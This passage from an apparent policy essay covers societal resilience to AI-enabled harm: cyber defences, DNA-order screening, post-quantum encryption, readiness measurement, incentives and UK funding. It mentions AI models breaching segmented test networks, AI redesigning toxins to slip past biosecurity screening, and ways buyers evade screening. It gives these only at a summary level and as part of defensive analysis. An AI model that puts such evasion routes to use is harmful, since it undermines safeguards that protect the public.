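| Separated networks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Usually, though old equipment can make it expensive |
| Tested offline backups | Yes, except for theft | Yes | If data is lost | Yes |
| Manual fallback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for essential services |
| Rule-based security fallback | Yes | If the security AI fails | Partly | Yes, if the tools already exist |
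| Human authorisation | Little | Yes | Little | Yes, for actions that are hard to reverse |
| Memory-safe software | For one large class of flaw | No | For some crashes | For new code, but less often for old code |
| Varied suppliers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only where an outage would be very costly |

### How good is the evidence?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks were fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content were not. There was little evidence of how well most measures worked against harm involving AI.

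More is known about ordinary hacking. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviews studies that measured the effects of security precautions. Reducing the number of exposed systems consistently ranked first, followed by prompt patching. Woods and Seymour both worked at Coalition, which sells insurance against hacking. An insurer can compare its customers' precautions with their claims, which few academics can do, but it also has products to sell. The studies predate the AI models of 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

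Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because simple statistics on security can give spurious results, as Woods and Böhme show in *SoK*. Suppose that a large hospital with strong security faces 100 attacks a year, of which 1% succeed, while a small one with weak security faces ten, of which 5% succeed. On average, the large hospital will suffer one break-in a year and the small one will suffer one every two years. Anyone who counted only break-ins would conclude that strong security does harm, even though it makes each attack one-fifth as likely to succeed.

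The benefit of backups is also hard to measure. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, ransomware victims whose backups had been compromised reported a median recovery cost of $3 million, compared with $375,000 for victims whose backups had survived. Working backups surely explain part of this difference. But organisations that protect their backups well probably do other things well too, so we can't tell from the survey how much backups save by themselves.

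Experiments avoid this problem, although they use artificial targets. In ExploitGym, standard defences stopped most of Claude Mythos Preview's exploits. Separated networks did worse in AISI's Zero Energy test, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, helped by the router mistake. But a typical attack took many hours, and nobody was monitoring the networks. Separation may therefore be most useful for giving staff time to respond. A hospital that separates its networks also needs someone to respond to alarms at night.

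CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how an Indiana University centre gathered the systematic studies it could find before designing security assessments for the state's local governments. The centre concluded that it could not reasonably adopt any existing standard in full. A town with one computer technician needs to know which five precautions to take first, and it can't learn that from a list of 150.

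### Screening orders for DNA

Measures that protect computers don't stop an engineered biological virus, but some of the same reasoning applies. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. The supplier's software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it matches, a specialist checks what the sequence does and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In the adaptation framework, this screening counts as avoidance because it denies someone with a harmful design the DNA needed to carry it out. It works whether the design came from an AI model, a textbook or the person's own research.

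Screening has gaps. A buyer can split a sequence among several suppliers, disguise it, find a supplier that doesn't screen, or make the DNA on a machine in their own laboratory. In a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The researchers worked with suppliers on an update that caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. People have to keep finding and fixing flaws in screening, as they do with other security software.

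Screening is low-regret for society because it costs little per order and delays few honest customers. It is less attractive to a supplier whose competitors don't screen, because those competitors can charge less and deliver faster. That is a reason to make screening compulsory, and to share warnings so that a customer refused by one company can't simply go to another.

Screening doesn't help against a natural outbreak or most laboratory accidents. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* covers both of these risks as well as deliberate attacks. Disease monitoring, vaccines and stocks of protective equipment are useful in all three cases, but they act after people have started to fall ill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, so there is a strong case for paying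 for both screening and these response measures.

### Replacing encryption before it fails

Backups don't protect secrets, so organisations also need encryption that will stay secure. Much of today's encryption relies on problems such as finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. Ordinary computers would take far too long, but mathematicians have known since 1994 that a powerful enough quantum computer could do it. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them if such a machine is built.

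An organisation has therefore left the change too late for some of its data if:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until someone can break the old encryption

Suppose that medical records must stay private for 30 years, the switch to quantum-resistant encryption will take five, and a quantum computer that can break today's encryption will exist in 20. The privacy period and the switch add up to 35 years, which is longer than the 20 years available. A spy who copies an encrypted record today will be able to read it in 20 years, ten years too soon.

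In 2024, NIST published its first standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

In late 2026, AI found weaknesses in both old and new encryption methods. Digg reported in November that Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old form of encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results from an internal Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA.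 It expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue switching to post-quantum encryption. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

The Record reported in December that US officials had urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Without the details, outsiders can't judge how urgent the matter is.

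Organisations can prepare without knowing which encryption method will fail first. They can list where they use encryption and buy products whose encryption can be replaced by an update. They can also combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST has chosen some methods that don't use lattices, which gives organisations an alternative if lattices prove weak. Organisations would lose little by making the list and buying updatable products even if the threat never arrived, but they could regret replacing every old medical scanner at once, unless the scanners send data that must stay secret for decades.

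### Can anyone measure readiness?

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how well a country could withstand harm from AI. They group the indicators under three headings:

- **Vulnerability** covers the conditions that expose a country to harm, such as its reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers the means to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as response teams, the number of security specialists and how quickly people install patches.
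- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term work, such as training, security standards and the screening of DNA orders.

Assessors would gather public statistics or ask officials and experts, then report a score or a label such as "high readiness". A government could use the results to decide what to strengthen, and an AI company could consult them before releasing a model in that country.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia and found several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practices across government. They did not calculate an overall score because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience, many of their sources only ranked countries against one another, and some data was out of date. The Global Health Security Index supplied useful detail on biological risks, but they found nothing equivalent for cybersecurity.

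The choice of weights can also decide which country ranks higher. Suppose country A scores 80 for emergency plans and 40 for patching, while country B scores 40 and 80. With equal weights, both score 60. If plans count for 70% of the total, A leads by 68 to 52, and if patching counts for 70%, B leads by the same margin. Choosing the right weights requires evidence about which indicator better predicts harm, and there is very little of it for AI.

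Some indicators are also poor proxies for what they are meant to measure. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating the number of security specialists from the number of users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. That figure is easy to get, but a country could have many programmers and no security specialist available to help a hospital at 2 a.m. The American experience of COVID-19 suggests that a timed exercise would probably reveal more than another count of plans and staff. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* describes a team that plans to measure which groups and systems are most vulnerable and to test possible protections in practice.

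### Why companies spend too little

On 16 November 2026, a software bug slowed payments at the American bank JPMorgan Chase. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* reports that customers of other banks also had trouble when they dealt with Chase. Those customers had no say in how much Chase spent on reliability.

Suppose a company runs the booking system for many clinics. The system has a 10% chance of a serious failure each year, which would cost the company £2m and cost the clinics and patients another £8m. The company could cut that chance to 4% by spending £500,000 a year.

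- The company would save £120,000 a year on average (6% of £2m), so it doesn't buy the protection.
- Society as a whole would save £600,000 (6% of £10m), so the protection is worth buying.

This can happen even when managers calculate the company's own costs correctly. Woods and Böhme found that stock markets were reacting less to cyber incidents over time, which gives managers even less reason to spend on security. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also finds that incentives are often misaligned with long-term resilience.

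### Rules, liability, insurance and public money

A government could require the company to buy the protection. The expected penalty for refusing would have to exceed the £380,000 that the company saves by not buying it (£500,000 − £120,000). If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine must be more than £3.8m. Rules work best for precautions that an inspector can easily check, such as a second proof of identity at login. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act already sets rules on the resilience of financial companies' technology. But rules take years to change, and a company may do only what the inspector checks.

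Liability lets the company choose its own precautions but makes it pay for the harm it causes. If the company had to cover the whole £10m, the protection would save it £600,000 a year, so the company would buy it. But if the company owned only £5m, it couldn't lose more than that, so the protection would save it only £300,000 a year and risking bankruptcy would be cheaper. Victims must also prove who caused the harm, which is difficult when an attack involves an open-weight model, a software flaw and a clinic that forgot to install a patch.

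Compulsory insurance can solve the bankruptcy problem. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, cover for the full £10m would cost £1m a year without the protection and £400,000 with it. The company would buy the protection to get the £600,000 discount, if the insurer could check that it worked. However, one flaw in widely used software could lead thousands of customers to claim at once, and an insurer might not be able to pay them all. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standard cyber policies. Governments would probably have to help with the remaining losses.

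A subsidy of just over £380,000 would also persuade the company, but taxpayers would then be paying to prevent harm that the company would otherwise cause. Public money is easier to justify when no one is clearly responsible or the people who need protection can't afford it, as with disease monitoring, volunteer-run software and small water companies. Bengio and colleagues also mention tax credits, government purchasing and promises to buy a product once someone has developed it.

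Politicians have reasons to underspend too. After November's outages, Moira Bergin, who directs the Democratic staff of a US House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the country was seeing the results of "deferred investment in security". She explained, according to MeriTalk, that "it is hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses."

### Britain's October pledges

In October 2026, Britain announced several large investments in resilience. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these:

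| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m extra | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65m | Disease monitoring and medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Using AI to find flaws in essential services and the wider economy |
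| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in credits for using their models. These could be very useful, but they can't pay for nurses or laboratory equipment. The laboratory may also come to depend on companies whose products are among the risks the government wants to manage.

The biosecurity money should be useful even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon, because natural outbreaks will continue. But the vulnerability centre may achieve little unless someone also pays to repair the flaws it finds, as with Project Glasswing's work on open-source software.

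CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts the whole package, including some spending unrelated to security, at about £600m. It notes that Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, so the package equals less than 7% of one company's annual costs. Among private pledges, Bengio and colleagues list a $2m resilience fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation for AI resilience and other causes. They still found known spending on resilience small compared with investment in AI.

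### Does resilience excuse reckless development?

AI companies may take less care to prevent damage if society promises to absorb it. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the objection that talk of resilience makes a technology's course seem inevitable and passes responsibility to the people who have to adjust, and add that technology companies have used the word to argue against regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said of the largest dangers, "No company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own", according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*. He is probably right, but the claim also benefits OpenAI, which would otherwise have to do more.

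The objection is a good reason to watch who pays. If hospitals spend £50m a year protecting themselves against a carelessly released model, the spending is a cost of that release, even in a year without attacks. A government could recover some of it by charging developers a levy or making them liable for foreseeable harm. This would give developers a reason to be careful while letting hospitals keep their backups.

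The concern that resilience takes pressure off developers is a weaker argument against resilience itself. Hospitals face attacks from people using open-weight models that nobody can recall, as well as power cuts and faulty updates that no AI company is responsible for. Leaving hospitals unprotected to put pressure on developers would mostly harm patients. Researchers who recommend resilience generally want it in addition to safer development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls resilience necessary for managing long-term risk, "particularly when prevention is difficult".

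Companies can also strengthen or weaken resilience. Simons and colleagues adapted the readiness framework to companies that supply AI agents and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. A company makes society more vulnerable when essential services come to depend on its agents. It helps people cope if it gives customers tools to notice and stop a failure, and it helps them adapt if it looks for weaknesses and reports what it learns. Public documents are limited evidence because they mostly show what a company says it does, but regulators could ask for the same information and check it.

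Jackson argues that countries also have a selfish reason to invest in resilience. If AI accidents become common, the country that loses least to them may gain the most from AI, even if another country developed the technology first. This argument is strongest for a government that counts everyone's losses, and weaker for a company whose accidents mostly harm other people, unless the law makes the company pay for the harm.
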